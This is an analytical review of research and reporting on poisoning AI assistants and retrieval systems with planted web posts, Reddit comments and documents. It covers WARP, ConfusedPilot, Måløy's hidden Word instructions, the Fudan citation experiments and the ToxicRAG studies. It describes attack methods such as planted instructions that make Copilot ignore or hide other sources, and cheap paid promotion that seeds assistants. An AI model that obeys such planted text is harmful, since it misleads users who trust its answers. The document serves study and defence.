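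NewsGuard's audits produced much higher figures than the academic study. In July 2024, ten chatbots repeated claims from the Russian operation Storm-1516 in 31.75% of cases, and the Pravda test of March 2025 also found about a third. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. Sadeghi says that the chatbots counted in the Pravda figure repeated the claims "as fact", so the two sides disagree about what NewsGuard counted. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies for blocking such claims, which gives it an interest in a high figure. The academic study and the Pravda test also covered different chatbots, so the gap between 5% and 33% can't be attributed to any one cause.

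Gaps in source coverage and seeding can both contribute to the problem. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will fill many voids without targeting them. The 56 planted pages show that deliberate targeting can succeed with far fewer articles.

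Sadeghi's account also points to a limit of the narrow-sourcing view. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda outlets. She blames the "saturation of the narrative" across dozens of sites. An assistant could therefore have a source coverage of one even if it cited ten websites about Jepp Hansen, because all ten could repeat the same source.

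### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a made-up article on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had heard companies were changing AI answers just by publishing blog posts. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. His article credited him with 7.5 hot dogs at the "2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International", an event that does not exist.

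Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were presenting the ranking as fact. *Hakovao sam ChatGPT i Google, i to za 20 minuta*, on the Serbian newspaper site Kurir, reports that some answers linked to Germain's page without making clear that it was the only source. Some answers also noted that the story might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, according to *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* on the Italian site Punto Informatico. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or had not picked up the page yet.

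Germain also invented a ranking of traffic officers who use hula hoops. During the interview, the host searched for it on Google, and the AI Overview (the summary above the search results) named several of the officers Germain had made up.

A later test gives some evidence that other pages matter. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article that put herself first at a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He told Scientific American that by then his claim had a BBC article and a few blog posts behind it, although the BBC article called it false. If he is right, repetition helped his claim even when the page repeating it debunked it. A majority model would count the BBC article as a vote against him.

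When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, ChatGPT called the story misleading and linked to Germain's post and to follow-up articles. It is unclear from Gizmodo's test whether the new coverage filled the void or the companies corrected this example by hand.

Jason Barnard, whose company Kalicube sells services to improve how AI systems present brands, thinks the test proves little. "That is not hacking," he said in The Next Web's *Why the “AI Is Easy to Trick” Narrative Misses* (2026). "It's filling a vacuum." He argues that an assistant with one source on a question nobody has asked can only reflect that source. For a real question, such as which marketing agency to trust, he says assistants compare several sources and fabricated claims tend to disappear. Gizmodo checked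 Google's search data and found no interest in the topic, which supports his first point.

Google defended itself in a similar way in 2024, after AI Overviews told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said the errors generally came from queries "that people don't commonly do", as MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported. According to Search Engine Land, Google said that nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* objects that Google itself advertises AI answers for uncommon questions, such as a request for a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dormitory.

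Rare questions are also common when taken together. Google has stated that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. Many of these were probably new wordings of familiar questions, so the share that leads into a data void is likely much smaller. Barnard and Germain agree that an answer with one source is easy to change. They disagree about how many of the questions people ask have so few sources, and neither gives a measurement.

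Barnard's claim about real questions is harder to reconcile with Germain's other findings. As Gizmodo recounts, AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came from press releases for the companies they recommended. People do ask those questions, and many web pages discuss hair transplants in Turkey, but the answers lacked a source with no stake in the recommendation.

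## The view that a wide search does not protect

On this view, when someone asks for a hair-transplant clinic in Turkey, an assistant that reads thirty pages instead of three mainly helps the clinics' marketers, who then have thirty places to put a recommendation. The extra searches may not add much variety either, because differently worded queries often return the same few pages. A short list of sources that strangers cannot edit could therefore be safer than the open web.

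### One bad source is enough

In the majority model, five sources can outvote a false claim. The rival model assumes that a single corrupt source puts the claim in the answer, whatever the other sources contain. The answer is then clean only if every source is clean. If each source has an independent chance p of carrying the claim, the formula for n sources is

P(corrupt answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each source independently has a 20% chance of corrupting an assistant's answer, an assistant that reads five sources gives a corrupt answer about 67% of the time, and one that reads nine does so about 87% of the time.

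| Sources | Majority rule, p = 0.2 | One bad source is enough, p = 0.2 | One bad source is enough, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 48.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 67.2% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 86.6% | 8.6% |

The last column shows why a controlled store is appealing. Nine sources with a 1% chance each carry less combined risk than one source with a 20% chance, and it takes about 22 of the 1% sources to reach the same risk. A lower p also reduces risk under the majority rule, so the two models differ only on the effect of adding sources.

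Copying between websites weakens this effect, just as it weakened the protection in the majority model. If, as before, all nine sources copy one original half the time, the answer is corrupt 53% of the time instead of 87%.

The model also gives a corrupt source the same influence however many others the assistant reads. Suppose instead that its influence is inversely proportional to the number of sources, so that the assistant always repeats a corrupt source it reads alone, but repeats it only one time in five when it reads five sources. The risk then falls only slightly, from 20% with one source to 18.5% with five and 18.3% with nine. A wide search therefore raises the risk only if each source's influence shrinks more slowly than this.

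How fast it shrinks probably depends on the task. When a user asks for good Mexican restaurants near Austin, the assistant can add an invented restaurant to five real ones. Praise for the real restaurants doesn't contradict praise for the invented one, and no honest reviewer has heard of it. Lists of recommendations therefore resemble the one-bad-source model. That model doesn't fit a single disputed fact, because the sources contradict each other. If one page says that the CCR8 trial is still recruiting and another says that it has stopped, the assistant has to choose between them or report both.

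When sources conflict, an AI assistant may still accept a false page if it comes first in the search results. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested AI agents in small artificial internets and put one plausible false source at the top of the results. The agents' performance dropped sharply, even though they could also reach correct evidence. The paper does not claim the same effect for false sources further down the list.

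Further searching may not correct the error either. *SafeSearch* (2025) added one unreliable website to each test, normally in the agent's first round of searching, which left later rounds for finding better evidence. When the experimenters moved the site to other rounds, the attack's success did not depend on a particular round. If later searches reliably corrected the agent, a site that appeared in the first round should have misled it least often.

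### The same few pages

The most detailed evidence for this view concerns deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech argue that these searches keep returning to a few pages that anyone can edit, even though outsiders cannot predict the queries and the agents read many pages. They call their attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

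The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an Xfinity internet contract, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and cryptocurrencies. All three agents used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. User-generated content made up 17% of the web addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which people seek advice from other users, so these shares don't describe web questions in general.

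A page is useful to an attacker if it turns up for many questions on the same topic. The study measures this as the page's recurrence:

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], added up over every question q in Q

Here Q is the set of questions on a topic, |Q| is the number of questions, and R(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q. The bracketed term is 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise. Recurrence is the share of the topic's questions for which the agent retrieves page u. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a Dyson, so the video has a recurrence of 1.

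The team counted a page as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on a topic. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40, and each agent had at least one such page in 10 or more of the 11 topics. Two questions is a low threshold, because some topics had 22 or 33. The 176 questions were also similar, since they consisted of 16 starting questions and ten rewordings of each. The study therefore shows that rewording a question often leads back to the same page, but it provides less evidence about how often different questions on a subject lead to the same pages.

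The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Xfinity but only one on weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate the results for weight loss.

### Thirteen words on one page

To test the attack, the team selected the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often for a topic. GPT-4o-mini wrote an advertisement for an invented product or service, rewrote it to appeal to AI assistants and shortened it to about 13 words. The Austin advertisement recommended an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca.

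To avoid posting the advertisement online, where real users could come across it, the researchers built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and the search service. When the target page appeared in the agent's results, GEOSTORM added the advertisement to the text that the agent received. They could not attack the commercial agents this way, because OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

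These are the results for one altered page per topic:

| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question, without an attack | 28.4 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Planted text reached the agent, all runs | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| Agent cited the altered page, all runs | 55.2% | 60.6% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product, all runs | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |
| Report named the invented product, only runs that the planted text reached | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |

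The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the last row. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues call it the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the introduction, they call it the share that mention the invented product, given that the search returned the altered page. The results table agrees with the introduction. The row above shows how often the attack worked from start to finish, which was 22–37% of the time. *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, in 404 Media, includes a quotation describing 13 words as enough to change the output "pretty consistently". That overstates the result, because the attack failed in most runs.

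The abstract also gives a citation rate of 30–53% after an attack on an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums. According to the tables, this figure comes from a test with three altered pages. It is again the share of reports that name the product, counting only runs that the planted text reached.

Some features of the main test favour the attacker. The program added the advertisement to the search snippet, the roughly 25 words shown with each result. A real attacker can post a comment on a Reddit thread but cannot choose which words Google puts in the snippet. The researchers also saw which pages each agent retrieved for the same questions before they picked a target. They did not measure how long such a comment would survive moderation.

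A second test addressed the snippet problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The team targeted three threads per topic and added a passage of about 130 words to the end of each, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents named the product in 18–31% of all runs. In the runs where the planted text reached them, they named it in 30–53%, compared with 42–62% in the test with three altered snippets. A thousand words of genuine discussion therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by only about ten percentage points, although the planted passage was also ten times longer than the text planted in the snippets.

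### Does a wider search find more planted text?

STORM retrieved the most pages and named the invented products most often over all runs. OmniThink retrieved the fewest pages and named the products least often. The one-bad-source model predicts this order. But the agents also differ in how they handle what they retrieve. OmniThink gives its model only the three passages that best match each section of the report, while Co-STORM puts every snippet into its notes. With only three agents, the study can't separate the effect of a wide search from the effect of these designs.

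Altering more pages mostly made the attack more effective. When the team altered three pages per topic instead of one, the share of all runs in which the report named the product rose to 46% for STORM, 41% for Co-STORM and 33% for OmniThink. When the team altered every page from one subreddit or forum, STORM's figure rose to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20% despite the extra exposure. The planted text reached OmniThink in 86% of those runs.

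The results by topic partly support the distinction between lists and disputed facts. Among runs that the planted text reached, STORM named the invented dating app in 82% of reports and the invented brunch restaurant in 70%, but it named an invented third product in only 18% of reports on whether a Roomba or a Dyson is better. Co-STORM's figures were 73%, 89% and 14%. A comparison of two named products leaves little room for another one. Cryptocurrency is an exception. The question "what crypto should I buy" invites a list, but STORM never named the invented coin, and Co-STORM named it in 30% of reports. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model is more sceptical of an unknown currency than of an unknown towing service.

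Most of these topic figures come from about ten runs each, and they are unstable. In the main test, Co-STORM named the invented Xfinity cancellation service in 41% of the runs that the text reached. In a separate test of text length on the same topic, it did so in 72% with a text of about 13 words. In that test, an eight-word text was usually cited but seldom led to a mention, while about 20 words brought Co-STORM and STORM close to their highest rates.

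Recurrence did not always predict exposure either. On the Roomba topic, the planted text never reached OmniThink, even though the rule for choosing targets should have picked the video that OmniThink had retrieved earlier for all 11 questions. The search results may have changed between the two sets of runs.

### Advice about supplements

After an early version of the study became public, Reddit moderators reported that companies were already trying something similar. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum describe peptide and hormone-therapy companies covertly posting there, hoping chatbots will pick up the text.

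The Cornell team then ran a test on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about substances with little or no reliable evidence behind them. Many of the substances were peptides that people inject or take to recover from injuries or slow ageing. The planted snippet imitated a user who had been disappointed by the substance and had switched to another, which the researchers had made up. They used only Co-STORM, again through GEOSTORM.

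The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and the invented compound appeared in the report for 46 of those (46.5%), or 10% of all questions. The overall rate was lower than in the main test because these questions were more varied than the rewordings used there, so the search retrieved the planted text less often. When the text did reach the agent, the compound appeared in the report about as often as in the main test.

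Zhang and colleagues describe this as the agent recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but they counted any report that contained its name. In the example they print, the report says some users switched to the fake compound and had better results. A reader could take that as a recommendation, though it is weaker than advice to buy the compound.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is to stop reading pages that anyone can edit. The team blocked eight user-generated platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran Co-STORM on all 176 questions. Without extra searches to replace the blocked pages, the number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' score from an automated grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

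The researchers write in the abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the measured losses are tiny. They say that neither measure is sensitive to what blocking removes, such as first-hand accounts from customers. That is plausible, but it also means the study has not shown that blocking does much harm. A fixed list of sites would still miss smaller forums and hacked websites.

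The second defence inspects the text before the agent uses it. The researchers tested three detectors, all based on how predictable the wording is to a language model, on 300 planted snippets and 300 genuine ones. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than what real Reddit users write, so a filter that discards odd wording would have removed the genuine comments first.

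Asking a language model to judge each snippet might work better. The team calculated that this would take 7–11% more model calls if the agent checks only user-generated pages and 33–61% more if it checks everything, but did not measure how many planted snippets it would catch. Their finding that input filtering fails therefore applies only to the detectors that use little compute.

Finally, they examined whether a manipulated report looks unusual. They compared each one with a clean report on the same question and found the two very similar, with scores of 0.86–0.89 where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on different questions from the same topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. Reports on the same question naturally resemble each other more than reports on different questions do, so a fairer comparison would use two clean reports on the same question. Even so, the result makes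 sense, because the attack adds a sentence or two and leaves the rest of the report unchanged.

### When the store is closed

If blocking open platforms has little downside, a deployer could go further and limit the assistant to documents the deployer controls. In the one-bad-source model, this lowers p. How far p falls depends on who can write to the store, and an organisation with thousands of staff may have thousands of possible attackers.

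In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files. They invented a clothing company in which Alice, a regional manager, writes in a report that fleece jacket sales are rising. Eve, a saleswoman who wants the company to leave the region, saves a false report that sales are falling and shares it with her colleagues. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

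Eve's false report did not work by itself. Copilot presented both documents, with links, and Bob could see that they disagreed. A second source protected him here, as the narrow-sourcing view predicts for a single disputed fact.

Eve then added a line saying that her document "trumps all other documents" and that Copilot should cite no others. Copilot now reported only the falling sales and left out Alice's report. When another line was added telling Copilot not to cite the document "for privacy reasons", the link to Eve's file also disappeared. A third line, marking the text as confidential, made Copilot refuse to answer the question. One bad source can therefore be enough to decide a disputed fact if it contains an instruction that makes the assistant ignore the other sources.

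Adding more genuine documents did not prevent planted ones from changing Copilot's answer. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted, the answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and five planted, it changed after 336 seconds. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to the time Copilot needs to index the files. They report only the delays, not how often the attack failed.

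Mandy (2024) warns, in a post for the security company Symmetry Systems also titled *ConfusedPilot*, that false information can persist after someone deletes the planted file. In the experiments, it lasted about 42 seconds after Eve deleted the file, or 74 seconds if she removed only the text. This could mislead someone who asks during that time, but the effect is brief. Symmetry's chief executive supervised the research, and the company sells tools for controlling access to data.

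Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues* that the same attacks apply beyond Copilot to many company assistants where staff have broad access to the underlying data.

### Copilot since 2024

Later cases showed that an attacker does not need to be an employee. Through a flaw called EchoLeak, an outsider could reach Copilot just by sending e-mails about subjects that staff were likely to ask about, such as human resources. The aim was to steal data rather than change an answer. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

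Microsoft (2025) describes several defences against planted instructions. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained to recognise known attacks. Microsoft accepts that some instructions will get past both, so it also restricts which files Copilot can read and blocks known ways of sending data out. Those last two measures limit data theft but do little for Bob, who is entitled to read Eve's report and only needs Copilot to weigh it properly.

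In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an advisory about a "tampering" flaw in Copilot that attackers could use to alter information but not to expose it. The company had already fixed the flaw, and the advisory does not say whether the attack involved planted documents.

A case from the following month is closer to ConfusedPilot. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in a Word document as small white text on a white background. Word removes the formatting before it passes the text to the model, so Copilot read instructions that a person would not notice. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report it was drafting. It also copied the hidden instructions into the new file, which could then affect the next report based on it. The user does not have to attach the document, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's own files,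 according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

Måløy reported the problem in March 2026. Microsoft's first fix, in early April, blocked his original wording, but he got around it with different wording the same week. A second fix in July moved Copilot to a newer model, and he got around that a day later. Microsoft told The Register that it had addressed his findings, while Måløy says the attack still worked when he published it on 28 July. He has not released the exact text or a success rate, so outsiders cannot check how reliable the attack is. He also tested document drafting, not question answering, so his results do not show whether Eve's wording from 2024 would still deceive Bob.

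The attacker in Måløy's case needs no account at the victim's company and only has to share a file, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Mandy advises companies to limit who can upload or change the documents that an assistant uses. Bolster suggests recording where each document came from and whether someone has approved it for the assistant, much as companies approve public statements before release. Either measure would keep Eve's report from Copilot until someone had checked it, but would also delay Alice's report.

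## Whether more sources lower the success rate

The majority model and the one-bad-source model make opposite predictions about what happens when an assistant reads more sources. One way to test them is to plant the same text where several assistants can find it and see whether the ones that cite more sites repeat it less often. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai did much of this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, which studied four AI search products from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six from China (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao).

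### Where the citations go

In March 2026, the team asked each assistant 120 questions, each in a fresh conversation. The questions covered products, technical documentation, news and personal experience in equal parts, and about half were in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, with 20.5% going to its 20 most-cited sites. Wenxin's were the most concentrated, at 70.8%. The publishing platform Baijiahao alone received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations, while Wikipedia, ChatGPT's most-cited site, received 3.2% of ChatGPT's.

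Ownership accounts for part of this. Baidu, which runs Wenxin, also owns Baijiahao, and Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share from the other assistants. ByteDance owns Doubao, and ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5 times their share from the other assistants. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* found the same tendency in Baidu's AI overviews, where most of the top sources were Baidu's own.

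The assistants also favoured different sites. On average, two assistants' top-20 lists had an overlap of 0.20 (sites on both lists divided by sites on either), or about seven shared sites. Someone who wants to reach several assistants therefore usually has to post in several places.

### Who can post on the cited sites

Wenxin's concentration on a few sites would be of little use to an attacker who couldn't post on the sites it cites most. The team chose 22 publishing platforms that the assistants cited heavily or widely. In April 2026, it tried to register three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 15 of the 22, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were each low or medium. On 18, posts went online within minutes or without any visible review.

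The team reached no publishing limit on GitHub, Facebook or LinkedIn. Anyone with an e-mail address can open a Reddit account, but new users need karma (points from other users' votes) before they can post freely, and moderators delete many posts. Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform, requires at least 1,000 followers, and Yahoo takes articles only from media partners. Almost anyone with a phone number can write for Baijiahao, which receives one in five of Wenxin's citations, and a new account can publish 15 articles a day.

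On average, ordinary users could publish on 12.7 of an assistant's 20 most-cited sites. Because this figure counts sites rather than pages, YouTube counts as open even when the assistant cites a broadcaster's video there. The share of cited pages that ordinary users could have published may therefore be smaller than the figure suggests.

### A protocol, a debate and a keyboard

For its main experiment, the team published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine platforms. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented technique for spacecraft fuel tanks that nobody else had written about. The second was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the articles added an invented statistic. The third was an invented keyboard. Each article contained markers, such as made-up figures and report numbers, so the team could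 recognise its own text in an answer. The team then asked all ten assistants five questions per topic every day for a week.

Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The team also calculated rates that start on the day an assistant first cited an article on the topic and leave out assistants that never did:

| Topic | Assistants that cited it | Cited, after first citation | Repeated a marker, after first citation | Cited, whole week |
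|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 38% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes each topic received a third of the answers. By this estimate, assistants cited the protocol articles about eight times as often as the articles on programmers' jobs. The rates after first citation differ only threefold because they leave out the seven assistants that never cited the articles on jobs.

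Existing articles about programmers' jobs may have crowded out the planted ones, as the narrow-sourcing view predicts. The keyboard is harder to explain this way, because it was as new to the web as the protocol, yet only three assistants cited it and its claims seldom entered their answers. The questions may be the reason, since an assistant can recommend a real keyboard to someone who wants one, but the protocol has no substitute. The team acknowledges that novelty, competition and the type of question all changed together, so it can't say which one mattered.

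Invented products got into answers more often in the WARP experiment than in the Fudan one, but the WARP researchers added text to pages that the agents already retrieved. The Fudan team had to publish new pages and wait for the assistants to find them.

An assistant can cite a planted article without repeating its false claims. Perplexity cited planted articles in 17 answers and never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated one in 23 of its 35 answers about the protocol. The team deleted the planted articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the ones about the protocol on each of the four remaining days of the test.

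### More topics, more posts and better sites

The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a television show. For each topic, it published one post on each of three platforms and asked three questions a day for a week. The test succeeded for nine of the ten topics, but a single citation or marker in a topic's 210 answers counted as success. The rates per answer are more informative, with 32.4% of the 2,100 answers citing a planted post and 28.8% repeating a marker.

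Citation rates ranged from 58.1% for a photography project to zero for an aroma storage box, whose name the assistants apparently misread. The test shows that the protocol's success was not a fluke, but because all ten topics were invented, it provides little evidence about subjects others have written about.

Two further tests compared the choice of site with the number of posts. In one, the team wrote pairs of matching articles about five remote travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The best-performing rarely cited site needed 20 posts to produce a citation or marker. A self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations within a week, even with 40 posts, much like the NYU Abu Dhabi experiment's new sites that nobody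 had submitted to Google.

In the second test, each of six invented gadgets had between one and 20 articles about it on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. One article brought 24 citations across the ten assistants, five brought 65 and 20 brought 128. Twenty times as many articles brought about five times as many citations, although each article count was tested on a different gadget. An attacker seems to gain more from choosing the right site than from posting more often, and concentration makes the right sites easy to identify.

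### A purchase for $14

The Fudan team found 13 companies already selling generative engine optimization or closely related marketing, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. It then chose a cheaper option and paid one provider $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT.

The team paid at 18:16. By 18:44, the provider had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated its invented details, which no assistant had included in its answers before the purchase.

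Four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, where the team's new accounts could not publish. The provider used older accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. The tests with new accounts therefore overstate the barriers for anyone willing to pay. However, the team made only one purchase, for a topic with no competing sources, and confirmed a citation by only one assistant. The result does not show what $14 would achieve for a real product.

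The team reported its findings to all ten platforms. The companies behind ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it in future product work.

### Comparing the ten assistants

Grok gave by far the most citations, 52.2 per question. Once it had cited a planted article on the protocol, it cited one in 93.7% of its answers on that topic. Wenxin, whose citations were the most concentrated, did so in 64.0%. DeepSeek, whose citations were the least concentrated, never cited one. The results for DeepSeek and Wenxin fit the view that spreading citations protects an assistant, but Grok's fit the view that more links give planted text more chances to be cited.

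The third column in the table below is the average of the top-20 shares for the four kinds of question. These averages are higher than the shares for all questions together because each kind of question has its own top 20. The last two columns count answers that cited a planted article. Each assistant gave about 35 answers per topic.

| Assistant | Citations per question | Share going to top 20 sites | Planted citations, protocol | Planted citations, all three topics |
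|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 52.2 | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubao | 14.5 | 59% | 30 | 39 |
| ChatGPT | 12.6 | 35% | 7 | 7 |
| Wenxin | 12.1 | 79% | 16 | 20 |
| Google AI | 10.4 | 43% | 15 | 15 |
| Yuanbao | 10.1 | 39% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 10.0 | 38% | 13 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 8.1 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | 6.9 | 34% | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen | 6.5 | 65% | 0 | 30 |

For the protocol, assistants that give more citations per question also cited the planted articles more often. The rank correlation is 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The rank correlation with concentration is lower, at 0.42. For all three topics together, concentration has the stronger correlation, at 0.75, compared with 0.35 for citations per question.

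Most of this reversal comes from Qwen, which gives the fewest citations and is the second most concentrated. It cited none of the planted articles about the protocol but cited those on the other two topics, a keyboard and a debate about jobs, 30 times. The comparison can't settle the dispute when one assistant's responses on two topics can reverse the result.

The assistants also differ in their models, search indexes, main languages, owners and how quickly they pick up new pages. Yuanbao cited a planted article in all five of its protocol answers after its first citation, but those answers cover only one day. DeepSeek also cited none of the pages for the ten later topics. Its search may not have included them, in which case its low concentration had nothing to do with the result.

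A more basic limitation is that the team measured concentration on 120 ordinary questions but tested manipulation with a protocol that only the team had written about. Every accurate-looking detail about the protocol therefore came from the team, however many sites an assistant usually cites. The test shows how easily a planted page gets into an answer, but not whether other sources would have outweighed it.

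### One planted text and a larger store

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the model the same and change one setting at a time. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from each of the three collections that Zou and colleagues had used and planted one text for each question. Each text presents the correct answer as an outdated belief, describes invented discoveries that overturned it and lists institutions that supposedly now support the attacker's answer.

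In one example, the correct answer is that Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but the planted text claims that newly found studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant. This claim weakens the protection from a second source, because a genuine page that names Wise seems only to repeat the old belief that the planted text claims to correct.

With five passages and four small models, the attack had these results:

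| Collection | Genuine passages in the store, per question | Searches that returned a planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | about 1.2 | 100% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 100% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | about 91 | 66% | 61–63% |

The attack succeeded least often in MS-MARCO, the store with the most genuine passages per question. There, the search returned a planted text for only 66% of questions. Dividing the success rate by that figure suggests that the models gave the attacker's answer in at least 92% of the cases where the text reached them. The genuine passages apparently helped by keeping the planted text out of the top five results, but made little difference once it was there.

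Lu and colleagues also enlarged the HotpotQA store from 1,000 to 100,000 passages, and their attack's success rate changed less than a rival attack's. However, they chose the added passages at random, so few would have been about the question. Enlarging a store gives an answer more sources only if the new documents address the same claim.

They then raised k from 5 to 100, which affected the three attacks differently. These stores were very small. In the Natural Questions test, 100 passages would have been almost half the store, counting the planted texts for other questions.

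The results are also noisy. With the same model, retrieval software and k, the attack succeeded for 88% of the Natural Questions items in the main test and 71% in a later one. An effect of changing k would need to be larger than this 17-point difference to be convincing.

### More passages and a second database

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings. They passed two, three or five passages to the model, used one or two databases, and planted false text in one or both. They also compared two models and three kinds of search, then used a regression to estimate the average effect of each setting.

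Raising k from two to five made a planted passage 9.2 percentage points more likely to reach the model. The change affected the attack success rate by less than 4.4 points in either direction on average, since it was not among the five largest effects and the fifth was 4.4. Retrieving more passages therefore exposed the model to more planted text without making the attack much more successful overall. However, a larger k often did raise the success rate when the system used weaker search methods.

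Adding a second, clean database lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 points and raised the share of correct answers by 6.0 points. When the attacker planted text in the second database too, the attack success rate rose by 6.2 points, to 1.8 points above the rate with a single poisoned database.

The clean database copied the first one's genuine content, so it added no new evidence. It may have helped because the same genuine passages then filled more of the retrieval slots. If so, the models responded to repetition, which an attacker can also create.

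The choice of model mattered more than either setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 16.9 points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout did. That difference is almost four times the effect of the clean database.

### What extra planted texts displace

A retrieval test in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the first planted text often causes most of the damage. The researchers kept the number of retrieved documents at ten and planted one, three or five texts per question in SciFact, a collection about scientific claims, and NFCorpus, which covers health. They did not ask a model to answer the questions, so the results show only what a model would have read.

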